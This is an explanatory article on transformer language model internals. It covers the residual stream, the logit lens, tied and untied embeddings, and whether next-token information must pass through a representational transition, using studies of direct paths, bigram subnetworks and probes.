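# Direct and short paths in transformers, and whether useful information must cross a representational transition

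## How a transformer turns a token into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every unit of text that could come next. The standard design is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) cover in a chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. Inside a transformer, each unit of text has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector initially describes that unit, and at the end the network uses it to score the candidates for the next one. Many accounts of these models therefore include a turning point where the vector goes from being mostly about the input to being mostly about the output. But transformers also have a shortcut around every layer, so some routes from input to output are very short and seem to leave no room for a turning point.

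Before a transformer processes the sentence "In 2008 Barack Obama won.", a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small and much-studied OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Frequent words are single tokens, and rare words are split into several. Tokenizers also tend to include the preceding space in a word's token. For example, "Ralph" is one token with a space in front of it and two ("R" and "alph") without (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). In the example sentence, each of the five words counts as one token, and the full stop is a sixth.

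### From token to logits

We follow the third position, which holds "Barack". The network looks the token up in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary item. The column for "Barack" is its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. If $t$ is a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the token's index, the lookup is the product $W_E t$. GPT-2 then adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, and the result is $x_0$.

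This $x_0$ is the first state of the residual stream: the vector that the network keeps at each token position, and to which every later component adds its output. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, here with $a_\ell$ for the summed output of the heads in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP:

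$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, by comparing a "query" vector made from $x_i$ with a "key" vector made from $x_j$. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions and passes it through two small matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$:

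$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

For instance, a head at the position of "Obama" might put most of its weight on "2008" and add a vector that makes an election verb more likely. Programmers usually implement the heads of a layer together, stacking their results and multiplying once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so we can treat each head as a separate module.

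The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix $W_{in}$, which typically makes it four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$ to return to the stream's size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector. The more strongly the pattern matches, the more of that vector the MLP adds to the stream.

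Neither kind of module overwrites the stream. Writing out the updates for all $L$ layers gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

and the starting vector for "Barack" is still there at the end as one term of the sum. A module can cancel something already in the stream, but only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads do this.

GPT-2 then normalizes the final vector by subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. (Each module also works on a normalized copy of the stream, but the stream itself isn't normalized.) The division makes it hard to separate the contributions of the terms that sum to the final vector, because the divisor depends on all of them. Ferrando and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to fix the standard deviation at its value from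 the actual run. Normalization then becomes a linear map plus a constant, which the neighbouring matrix can absorb.

Then comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row per vocabulary item. The inner product of a row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, which turns 50,257 scores into probabilities:

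$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}(x_L)\big)$$

where LN stands for the normalization. Only differences between logits matter. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

### The target is the next token

During training, the target at each position is the next token. The position that starts as "Barack" has the target "Obama", and the next position, which starts as "Obama", has the target "won". A head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so no position has access to its own target, and the network can learn from all the positions of a text in parallel. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) see a tension between the shortcuts, which keep carrying token $i$ forward, and training, which adjusts the vector to predict token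 $i+1$.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If "Obama" follows "Barack" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.11 nats. If "won" follows "Obama" and the model gave it only 0.02, the loss is 3.9 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or 10.82 nats, on any text.

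Trained models do far better than that. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured 3.500 nats for the original smallest GPT-2 on one test set, or a typical probability of about 1 in 33 for the right token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a power law to the losses of many models and found that doubling the parameters outside the embeddings multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Near 3.5 nats, that is a reduction of less than 0.2, so a difference of a few tenths of a nat is large at that level. The first reductions from 10.82 are much easier, since a model can cut several nats by learning which tokens are common and which are rare.

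A model can remove some of its loss using the current token alone. This is called bigram prediction. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) defines an n-gram model as one that predicts each token from only the previous $n-1$ tokens, and a bigram model is the simplest useful case. Elhage and colleagues point out that "Barack" is an excellent basis for a bigram prediction because "Obama" so often comes next. It is much harder to predict what follows "Obama" from that token alone, since it could be "was", "said", "administration" or a comma, and the model must use earlier context such as "In 2008" to favour "won".

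*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines $H_n$ as the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from the last $n$ tokens. It is a property of the text, and it falls as $n$ grows. A bigram predictor therefore cannot get below $H_1$, however good its weights. To get below $H_1$, a transformer has to use information from earlier tokens, which can reach the prediction only through attention.

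### One table or two

The matrices $W_E$ and $W_U$ each hold one vector per vocabulary item. In a model with tied embeddings, both use the same table, so $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$, $W_U = W_E^\top$. GPT-2 has tied embeddings. So do the Gemma models and the smaller Qwen3 models, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, while Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep two separate tables. Smaller models tend to be the tied ones, even within a family, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 among the tied models.

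One reason for tying is that it saves parameters. A table for the smallest GPT-2 has 38.6 million parameters, and the untied model that Thomas trained with the same design had 163 million in total, so the second table made up nearly a quarter of the model. The extra table also doesn't reliably improve small models. In *onóna* (2026), a paper on a design that shares two tables between input and output, the untied comparison model with 142 million parameters finished 0.009 nats worse than the tied one.

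When the tables are separate, they end up quite different. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding with its unembedding vector in several untied models and found the two largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues measured this in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Applying the best linear map from one table to the other raised the similarity to 0.574, so a single matrix can undo a good part of the difference.

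They also compared the untied tables with the single table of a tied OLMo-1B. The tied table resembled the output table (0.719 after a linear map) more than the input table (0.525). They attribute this to the output end sending much stronger training signals to the shared table early in training.

"Conversion" therefore means different things in different models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score outputs, so the network has to turn the vector for "Barack" into one that represents "Obama" in that matrix. In an untied model, which uses separate matrices, the starting vector may not represent any token in the output matrix, because training never required it to.

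### Looking at the vectors in between

The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so anyone can apply the unembedding early. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced with GPT-2. It replaces the final vector in the formula above with an intermediate one:

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = W_U\, \text{LN}(x_\ell)$$

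Applying the lens to the "Barack" position after layer 6, for example, gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. If "Obama" scores highest, the vector already indicates the next token, but if "Barack" does, the vector still resembles the input. Ferrando and colleagues describe the lens as showing what the model would predict if it skipped all the later layers. In a tied model, applying the lens to a bare embedding mostly gives back the token itself, because a vector tends to have a large inner product with itself.

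Nonsense from the lens is harder to interpret. As nostalgebraist observed, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would still produce gibberish. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the lens doesn't produce plausible predictions. Their tuned lens first passes each layer's vector through a linear map and shift trained for that layer. It recovers more, but the trained map does some of the converting itself, which is a problem when the dispute is about conversion.

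A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to recover a chosen property, such as the identity of the current token, from the vectors at some layer. High accuracy means that the vectors contain this information in a simple form. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it is not evidence that the network uses the information. A probe with enough training data may also partly learn the task by itself.

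Researchers test what the network uses through ablation, which means replacing a module's output during a run and measuring how much the prediction changes. The replacement may be zeros, the module's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. If zeroing one head at the "Obama" position makes "won" much less likely, the head mattered there. However, zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and later modules sometimes compensate for the missing one, so an important head can seem unimportant. The measured effect also combines the module's direct contribution to the logits with its indirect effect through later modules.

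Lys and colleagues argue that because the target is offset from the input, a trained model "must, at some depth, transition" from vectors anchored to the current token to vectors oriented toward the next one. This seems almost unavoidable for the residual stream as a whole, since a vector that starts as "Barack" has to end up favouring "Obama". But the final vector is a sum that includes the original embedding of "Barack", which reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. This leaves open whether useful information about the next token must be converted inside the network or can reach the output without conversion.

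## What it means to say that every useful path crosses a transition

Lys and colleagues argue for a turning point by noting that the residual stream at position $i$ starts as the embedding of the current token, $t_i$, while training scores the final vector against the next token, $t_{i+1}$. These tokens usually differ, so the vector has to change somewhere in between. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist had made a similar point, writing that GPT "has a deadline" because the more layers it uses on something that looks like token $i$, the fewer it has left for producing token $i+1$.

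Both versions also rely on the premise that a vector representing a token can't be a good prediction of what follows it. This is plausible for a tied model, but the design of an untied model doesn't rule out an embedding that does both.

The premise about training also needs a qualification. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, point out that a token's vector in a language model both predicts the output at its own position and supplies information to later positions. The "Barack" position may therefore have to keep "Barack" available to later heads well after it has begun to favour "Obama". Only the final vector doesn't supply information to later positions, because no head reads it.

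Lys and colleagues claim less than their word "must" suggests. They call the transition "gradual and only loosely defined" and say that different tokens in one sequence may change at different depths. The logic doesn't support a stronger claim. Suppose we apply the logit lens after every layer and subtract the logit of "Barack" from the logit of "Obama". If the difference starts negative and ends positive, it must change sign somewhere, but it could do so once or five times. If it starts at −5.5 and each of 12 layers adds 1, the sign changes in layer 6, even though layer 6 did the same as every other layer. The location of the transition also depends on how we measure it. In two models with 32 billion parameters, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found that after layer 1 a trained lens already ranks the model's final choice first at about 20% of positions,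 while the logit lens almost never does.

Lys and colleagues also conjecture that what remains of $t_i$ can interfere with the prediction, which they call "input-output leakage". But they grant that relying on $t_i$ is "a useful prior for local patterns". "Barack Obama" is a local pattern, so the remainder might help there.

### Three readings

"Every useful path crosses a transition" can be read in three ways. On the whole-state reading, the residual stream vector as a whole must become output-oriented at some depth. The argument above supports only this reading. On the per-path reading, each useful path from input to output contains a module that converts information about the input into information about the output. On the common-location reading, this conversion happens at the same place in the network for all useful paths.

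The whole-state reading doesn't imply the per-path reading, because a sum can come to represent something different while one of its terms stays the same. Suppose the embedding of "Barack" contributes 5 to the logit of "Barack" and 2 to the logit of "Obama", and an MLP then contributes −6 and 1. The total was higher for "Barack" and is now higher for "Obama", but two thirds of the "Obama" logit comes directly from the embedding.

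The per-path reading doesn't imply the whole-state reading either. In an untied model, the embeddings could lie in directions that have no effect on the unembedding's output, so every useful path would have to go through a module. If the embedding is also much longer than the vectors that the modules add, the final vector will still point mostly along the embedding. Measured by cosine similarity, it would still represent the current token, even though the output depends only on the small part that the modules added.

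Neither of these readings implies a common location. The 12 equal layers above have a sign change at one depth, but all 12 contribute, and each could be converting information on a path of its own. Whether a common location implies the other readings depends on what that location is. If it is a particular MLP, then every useful path contains a converting module and the per-path reading follows. If it is the embedding table, no head or MLP needs to convert anything, and the vector may be output-oriented from the start. The common-location reading would then be true and the other two false.

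Different findings would refute each reading:

- **Whole-state:** an accurate model whose stream is output-oriented from the start, or still input-oriented at the end, by whatever measure the claim uses. If the measure is the logits themselves, only the start is in doubt, because training makes the final logits favour likely next tokens.
- **Per-path:** a single useful path without a converting module. The direct path is the cleanest candidate because it contains no modules. For a path through a head, one would also have to show that the head only moves information and doesn't convert it.
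- **Common-location:** two useful paths on which the conversion happens in different places. *Bigram Subnetworks* cites work by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), who found neurons in all layers that respond to specific tokens and promote the tokens that tend to follow them. If the paths through those neurons are useful, there is no common location.

### Passing a depth without entering a module

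The whole-state and per-path readings are easy to confuse because a path can "pass" a point in two senses. A small residual network makes the difference clear. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use one with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$:

$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad Y = A + f_1(A)$$

We can take the two functions to be MLPs acting at a single position. To draw the network as a graph, start with a node for the input $x$. One arrow goes from $x$ to $f_0$ and another goes around it, and the two routes meet at $A$, where the network adds them. From $A$, one arrow goes to $f_1$ and another goes around it, and these meet at $Y$, the final state. There are four ways through:

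| Path | Enters $f_0$ | Passes $A$ | Enters $f_1$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to A \to Y$ | no | yes | no | 0 |
| $x \to f_0 \to A \to Y$ | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| $x \to A \to f_1 \to Y$ | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1 \to Y$ | yes | yes | yes | 2 |

All four paths pass through the residual stream states $x$, $A$ and $Y$, but neither $f_0$ nor $f_1$ is on all four. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes the same point about causes in neural networks. We can view the entire residual vector at the end of a layer as a bottleneck for all the information, but there is no reason to expect one at any single neuron or head.

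If a study places the transition at layer 17, the direct path passes layer 17 in the sense that the original embedding is one of the terms in the vector there. The embedding is in the vector at every other layer too, so its presence at layer 17 is not evidence that it was converted there. Terms can also share a vector without affecting each other. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, and that two heads can easily write to separate parts of it.

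For information from earlier tokens, the shared point at each depth is the whole row of vectors, one per position, because attention can move information between positions. In the text "In 2008 Barack Obama", the information about "2008" starts in the stream at the "2008" position. If a head in layer 4 brings it to the "Obama" position, it was not in the "Obama" stream at layers 1 to 3.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the graph to test claims about particular paths. They give each path its own copy of the input:

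$$Y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When the four copies are equal, this is the original network. Replacing only $x_3$ with another text changes the path through both layers and leaves the other three unchanged. Changing the output of $f_0$ as a whole can't do this, because it would also change the path from $f_0$ straight to the output. We can therefore use sets of paths to state some hypotheses that we couldn't state with sets of modules.

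They applied the method to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Its second layer had two induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. The hypothesis that the copied content comes straight from the embedding, skipping the first layer, explained 64.1% of the heads' effect. On this scale, 0% means the hypothesis is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the original model on every example. Allowing the copied token to also reach the induction heads through the first-layer heads raised the score to 86.2%. The route around the first layer therefore carried useful information but didn't account for the heads' full effect. That route still entered an induction head, so the result leaves the per-path reading open.

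### Useful alone or useful in company

A path can be useful because its term lowers the loss, either by itself or when added to all the other terms. When paths are redundant, a path can be useful in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose the next token at some position is "Obama" 90% of the time and "was" 10% of the time, and the model only has to choose between them. Two paths each triple the odds of "Obama" by adding $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to its logit.

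| Paths in use | Probability of "Obama" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| either one | 0.75 | 0.398 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.325 |

Each path reduces the loss by about 0.30 nats on its own, but by only about 0.07 nats when the other is already present. Using both gives the lowest possible loss, so removing either one during training would not reduce it further.

The disagreement can be worse than this. If each path multiplied the odds by nine, either one alone would give the ideal 90%. Together they would give almost 99% and raise the loss to 0.452, so each path would be as good as possible alone but harmful when added to the other. Training works against this, because shrinking either term lowers the loss.

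Other terms are useful only in combination. In a tied model, for example, a module that cancels the embedding's high score for the current token has almost no value alone but may be very valuable when combined with the direct path. *Bigram Subnetworks* draws a similar distinction for circuits (parts of a network that perform some function). A circuit is sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates another circuit's function, and necessary but not sufficient if it performs a unique part of a function.

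Trained models contain redundancy of this kind. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), removing any single second-layer head had virtually no effect on accuracy, except for one head whose removal lowered it by 1%. The researchers also tested each second-layer head alone by switching off the others in that layer. The strongest head alone worked about as well as all the others together, so they could replace it.

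The effect can be hard to see even when researchers remove a whole group. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers removed all the "Name Mover Heads" they had identified in GPT-2 small as copying the right name into the prediction. The logit difference that measured the model's performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Mueller distinguishes this kind of redundancy, in which backup heads change their contribution when the main heads are gone, from the kind in which both causes act at once, as when two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of the second kind in a large language model, and noted that simultaneous contributions usually add up, so that each has some measurable effect. The two paths in the table fit this pattern, since an effect of 0.07 nats is small but not zero.

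There are compromises between the two definitions. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists the Shapley value alongside removing or including one part at a time. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, and it would give each path in the table about 0.18 nats. Elhage and colleagues instead add paths in order of length, starting with the direct path, and record how much each step lowers the loss. They therefore measure the direct path alone and longer paths with the shorter ones already included.

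The per-path reading only requires a path to be useful by itself. A path that lowers the loss by itself has brought information to the output in a form that the unembedding can use, even if other paths bring the same information. Whether the trained model would get worse without the path depends instead on how much the path lowers the loss when the other paths are present.

A path's measured value also depends on the baseline. A path that always favoured "the" and the comma would look very useful compared with a uniform guess over the vocabulary, even though it ignored the current token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own scale and suggest, as one alternative baseline, the loss from predicting overall token frequencies. A path that beats this baseline must use information about the current token.

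### What if the embedding table does the converting?

The direct path may not be a counterexample, because the embedding table is itself trained. The vector for "Barack" could already contain a component that the unembedding maps to "Obama". The path would then skip every layer but still include the conversion, which would happen in the embedding lookup. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist considered a hidden relationship between a token's embedding and the model's next-token prediction, but wasn't convinced. If it existed, the earliest layers should decode to simple guesses about the next token, but they decoded to nonsense just as often.

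*Bigram Subnetworks* tests this more directly. Chang and Bergen removed everything between the embedding and the unembedding except normalization, and compared the resulting predictions with those of a true bigram model. The correlation between the two sets of token-level losses was 0.305 in Pythia 160M, 0.628 in Pythia 1B and 0.680 in a retrained GPT-2 small. Adding a single fitted linear map between the embedding and unembedding raised the correlations to 0.615, 0.936 and 0.921. The embedding and unembedding alone therefore do only part of the conversion, but in two of the three models one extra matrix does most of the remainder. Because these results are correlations rather than losses, they don't settle whether the direct path is useful.

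The tied version of OLMo-1B has an embedding table that looks more like an output table than the untied version's does, but its embeddings are a worse starting point for predicting the next token. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the bare embeddings of each version and measured how far the lens's predictions were from the model's final ones. The gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 in the untied version. A vector can be well suited to scoring "Barack" as an output without containing much about "Obama", the likely next token.

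For the direct path, it may not even make sense to ask which of the two tables does the converting. Leaving normalization aside, its scores depend only on the product $W_U W_E$, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_U W_E = (W_U R^{-1})(R W_E)$$

We can therefore move a linear conversion from one table to the other without changing the path's scores. In a full model, the heads and MLPs would need matching changes. Tying the tables rules out most choices of $R$.

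Even if a model's embeddings do help to predict the next token, as the objection claims, the whole-state reading can still be true of that model, as long as the predictive component is small and the vector mostly represents the current token. If the predictive component dominates, the stream is output-oriented before the first layer and the whole-state reading is false.

The per-path reading is false either way, because the direct path is useful and contains no head or MLP. Counting the embedding table as a converting module would remove this counterexample, but every path starts at that table, so any useful path could then count as converted and no measurement could refute the claim. The claim would also no longer be about what happens between the layers.

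The common-location reading could be right with the embedding table as the common location, but only if the heads and MLPs do no useful conversion themselves. Chang and Bergen's results make that unlikely. In Pythia 1B, the correlation with bigram predictions rose from 0.628 with the tables alone to 0.987 with the best bigram subnetwork, and such subnetworks consist mostly of MLP parameters.

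## Where representations have been measured to change from current token to next token

Several groups have tried to find the depth at which a transformer's vectors change from describing the current token to indicating the next one. Their answers range from the first layer to the last two layers. They studied different models and used different measures, so a reported depth is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

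### Decoding each layer with the logit lens

Lys and colleagues place the transition about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and tied embeddings. They applied the logit lens to the embeddings and the output of every layer. One of their examples contains the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". At the position of "chord", the lens gives "chord" up to layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and then "into", which is the correct next word. At the position of "musical", it gives "musical" up to layer 20 and then "instrument", a sensible but wrong prediction. At several other positions, the lens gives junk tokens in the middle layers, such as "AnchorStyles" and "BoxDecoration", which look like names from computer code.

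They then took 1,000 random sequences from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. At every layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token and how often they included the actual next token. Next-token matches begin to outnumber current-token matches around layer 17. This is an average, because the change is gradual and its depth varies between tokens. The next-token count also depends on how well the model predicts the next token. If "chord" follows "musical" but isn't among the top five, that position never counts as a next-token match, even though its vector plainly indicates some next token from layer 21 on.

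A top-five count can jump when a vector has barely moved, so they also used continuous measures. One is the cosine similarity between the vector and each of the two tokens' embeddings. Another is the vector's position along the line from the current token's embedding $e_i$ to the next token's embedding $e_{i+1}$:

$$s = \frac{(x_\ell - e_i)\cdot(e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert^2}$$

This score is 0 at the current token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. Values in the middle are hard to interpret. If the two embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, any vector perpendicular to both scores exactly 0.5, so a vector unrelated to either token looks half converted. This matters for a model whose middle layers often decode to neither token.

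Lys and colleagues repeated the continuous measurements on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 and found similar transitions at other depths. However, their reason for decoding intermediate vectors is that one table serves both ends of the model. That is true of Gemma 2 and the small Llama 3.2 models, but Mistral-7B's published configuration has separate tables, and they don't explain which table they used for it. The choice makes a difference:

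- With the unembedding table for both tokens, the starting vector need not resemble its own token, because a token's two vectors can be almost perpendicular, as they are in the untied OLMo-1B.
- With the embedding table for both tokens, the final vector has no particular reason to approach the next token's embedding, because the model never uses that table to score anything.
- With one table for each token, the two ends of the line come from tables that training never forced to agree, and the halfway point has no clear meaning.

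In an untied model, then, the logit lens can show when the next token becomes readable, but measuring how the vector moves away from the current token requires a separate comparison with the embedding table.

Even in a tied model, the lens can't decode a prediction stored in rotated coordinates, so Gemma may already be predicting the next token in its middle layers, where the lens produces junk. Layer 17 is best understood as the depth by which the next token is typically readable in the output coordinates, though the model may have had the information much earlier.

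### A sharp turn in the first layer

*Bigram Subnetworks* places the main change at the other end of the network. Chang and Bergen recorded the vectors at every layer for 128,000 tokens in context. For each layer, they fit two square matrices using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. One matrix maps the layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, and the other maps them forward to the final vectors, just before the unembedding.

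A matrix like this stretches some directions and rotates others. They ignored the stretching, since scaling a feature doesn't change its direction. To measure the rotation, they computed the angle in the complex plane of each of the matrix's eigenvalues, which have the form $a \pm bi$. The median angle over all the dimensions, from 0 to 180 degrees, summarizes how much the matrix turns the vectors.

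In GPT-2 large, the first layer raises the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and lowers the rotation forward to the output from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. No other layer changes these angles as sharply. But the first layer removes only about a third of the forward rotation, and the other 35 layers remove the remaining 46 degrees. A vector still that far from the output could easily decode to nonsense, so a sharp early change in these angles is compatible with a late change in the logit lens results.

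The angles measure how much the vector still has to turn, not whether it contains a prediction. In some models, a single linear map from the bare embeddings can come close to bigram predictions, so the information was available before layer 1, although the map had to rotate the embeddings a lot.

### The subnetwork that makes bigram predictions

Chang and Bergen also looked for the parameters responsible by searching trained models for a small subset that makes bigram predictions when every other parameter is set to zero. They used GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open research models) at sizes up to about a billion parameters.

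Their method is called continuous sparsification. The model's own parameters stay frozen. Each one gets an extra number, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the parameter. Training adjusts only these extra numbers, to minimize

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\, \text{MaskedModel}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

where $P$ is the true bigram distribution and $M$ is the mask. The last term is the average mask value, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser subnetwork. During training the sigmoid becomes steeper and steeper, which pushes the values toward 0 or 1, until fewer than 1% are still undecided and the researchers can round them. The search masks parameters in the attention heads and MLPs but leaves the embedding, unembedding and normalization parameters alone. Since the residual connections stay in place too, every subnetwork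 includes the direct path.

For each model, the best subnetwork's token losses had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the bigram model's. The full models' correlations were between 0.58 and 0.74, since they also use context. Whatever the size of the model, the correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters, and much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings (about 1.4 million) reached 0.959.

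More of these parameters are in the first MLP than in any other block. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLPs and 17.9% in attention. Most of the attention parameters are in the matrices that determine what a head outputs, rather than which tokens it attends to, which makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't need earlier tokens. The subnetwork also spreads to more layers as training goes on. Half a million parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest this may be because the model later reuses these parameters for subtler predictions.

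The subnetworks reproduce the first layer's turn away from the input and toward the output. In Pythia 160M, the subnetwork's first layer increases the rotation relative to the input from 0 to 47.0 degrees and reduces the rotation relative to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same size and layout produce much smaller changes.

The existence of such a subnetwork may be only limited evidence, because the mask search is itself a powerful form of training and also worked fairly well on untrained models. The table gives the correlation with bigram predictions for the best subnetwork in each case.

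| Model | Trained | Untrained | Untrained, with trained embeddings and unembeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

When the embedding and unembedding tables are trained, the mask search finds a bigram subnetwork in random layers about as well as in trained ones. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that training built a bigram mechanism into the layers. The subnetwork's location isn't conclusive either, because its parameters concentrate in the first MLP even in an untrained model. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients, which would affect the mask search as well as ordinary training.

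The ablations are better evidence. Zeroing the bigram subnetwork in the full model greatly increased the loss on ordinary text and made the model repeat one frequent token. Zeroing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. The mask search also found an "optimal" subnetwork, the sparse subnetwork that best imitated the full model. Zeroing this optimal subnetwork, which was slightly larger than the bigram one, did about as much damage as zeroing the bigram one, and sometimes less. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork lies within the optimal one, which is 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance.

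So the parameters matter a great deal, more than their number would suggest, but it is less clear that they matter because of bigram predictions. Later layers depend on the first MLP's output, so removing some of its most important weights could disrupt them for many reasons. Chang and Bergen don't claim that full models make hidden bigram predictions in early layers, and they note that other parameters might be able to serve the same function. The rotation in the full model is stronger evidence for an early change because it doesn't depend on the mask search.

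### Losing the previous token in the last two layers

A third result shows an abrupt change at the very end, but for a different kind of information. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recover the token before the current one, which is "Barack" at the "Obama" position in our example sentence. This information isn't in the position's embedding. An attention head has to bring it in, and later heads can use it to find earlier places where the same pair of words occurred.

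The model was a 12-layer transformer with 92 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 nats at layer 12, which means the probability it typically gave the right token fell from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 54.

The final vector, at layer 12, still contains more information about the previous token than the current token alone would provide, since a bigram baseline for the same task has a loss of 5.24 nats. As Kim notes, a probe can also fail to recover information that the model uses. The next-token probe on the final layer had a loss of 3.69 nats, while the model's own output layer, which is also linear apart from normalization, had a loss of about 2.87 nats on the validation text.

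Kim also found that the current token becomes harder to decode with depth even in networks with random weights. Some information about the input is lost just because each layer adds vectors to the residual stream. Evidence that the current token fades is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to convert it into a representation of the next token.

An ordinary transformer may keep the previous token until so late because, as Voita and colleagues pointed out, each vector has to supply later positions with information as well as make its own prediction. Kim separated these jobs by building models with two stacks of layers. A "state" stack processes the text, and a "prediction" stack reads the state vectors through attention and produces the next-token scores. Nothing goes back from the prediction stack to the state stack. Only the prediction stack's output enters the loss, so training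 changes the state stack only in ways that help the prediction stack. In the Two-tower version, each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth. In the Sequential version, every prediction layer reads the final state.

With 12 layers in each stack, the Sequential model's state vectors still had a previous-token probe loss of 2.03 nats at their last layer, and they never became good predictors of the next token. Across the models with separate stacks, the next-token probe on the last state layer stayed close to the bigram baseline, while the probe on the prediction stack reached about 3.5 to 3.7 nats. The prediction stack lost information about the previous token gradually, with probe loss rising from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. The abrupt change in the ordinary transformer thus seems to come from using the same vector to keep context for later positions through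 most of the network and to predict the next token at the end.

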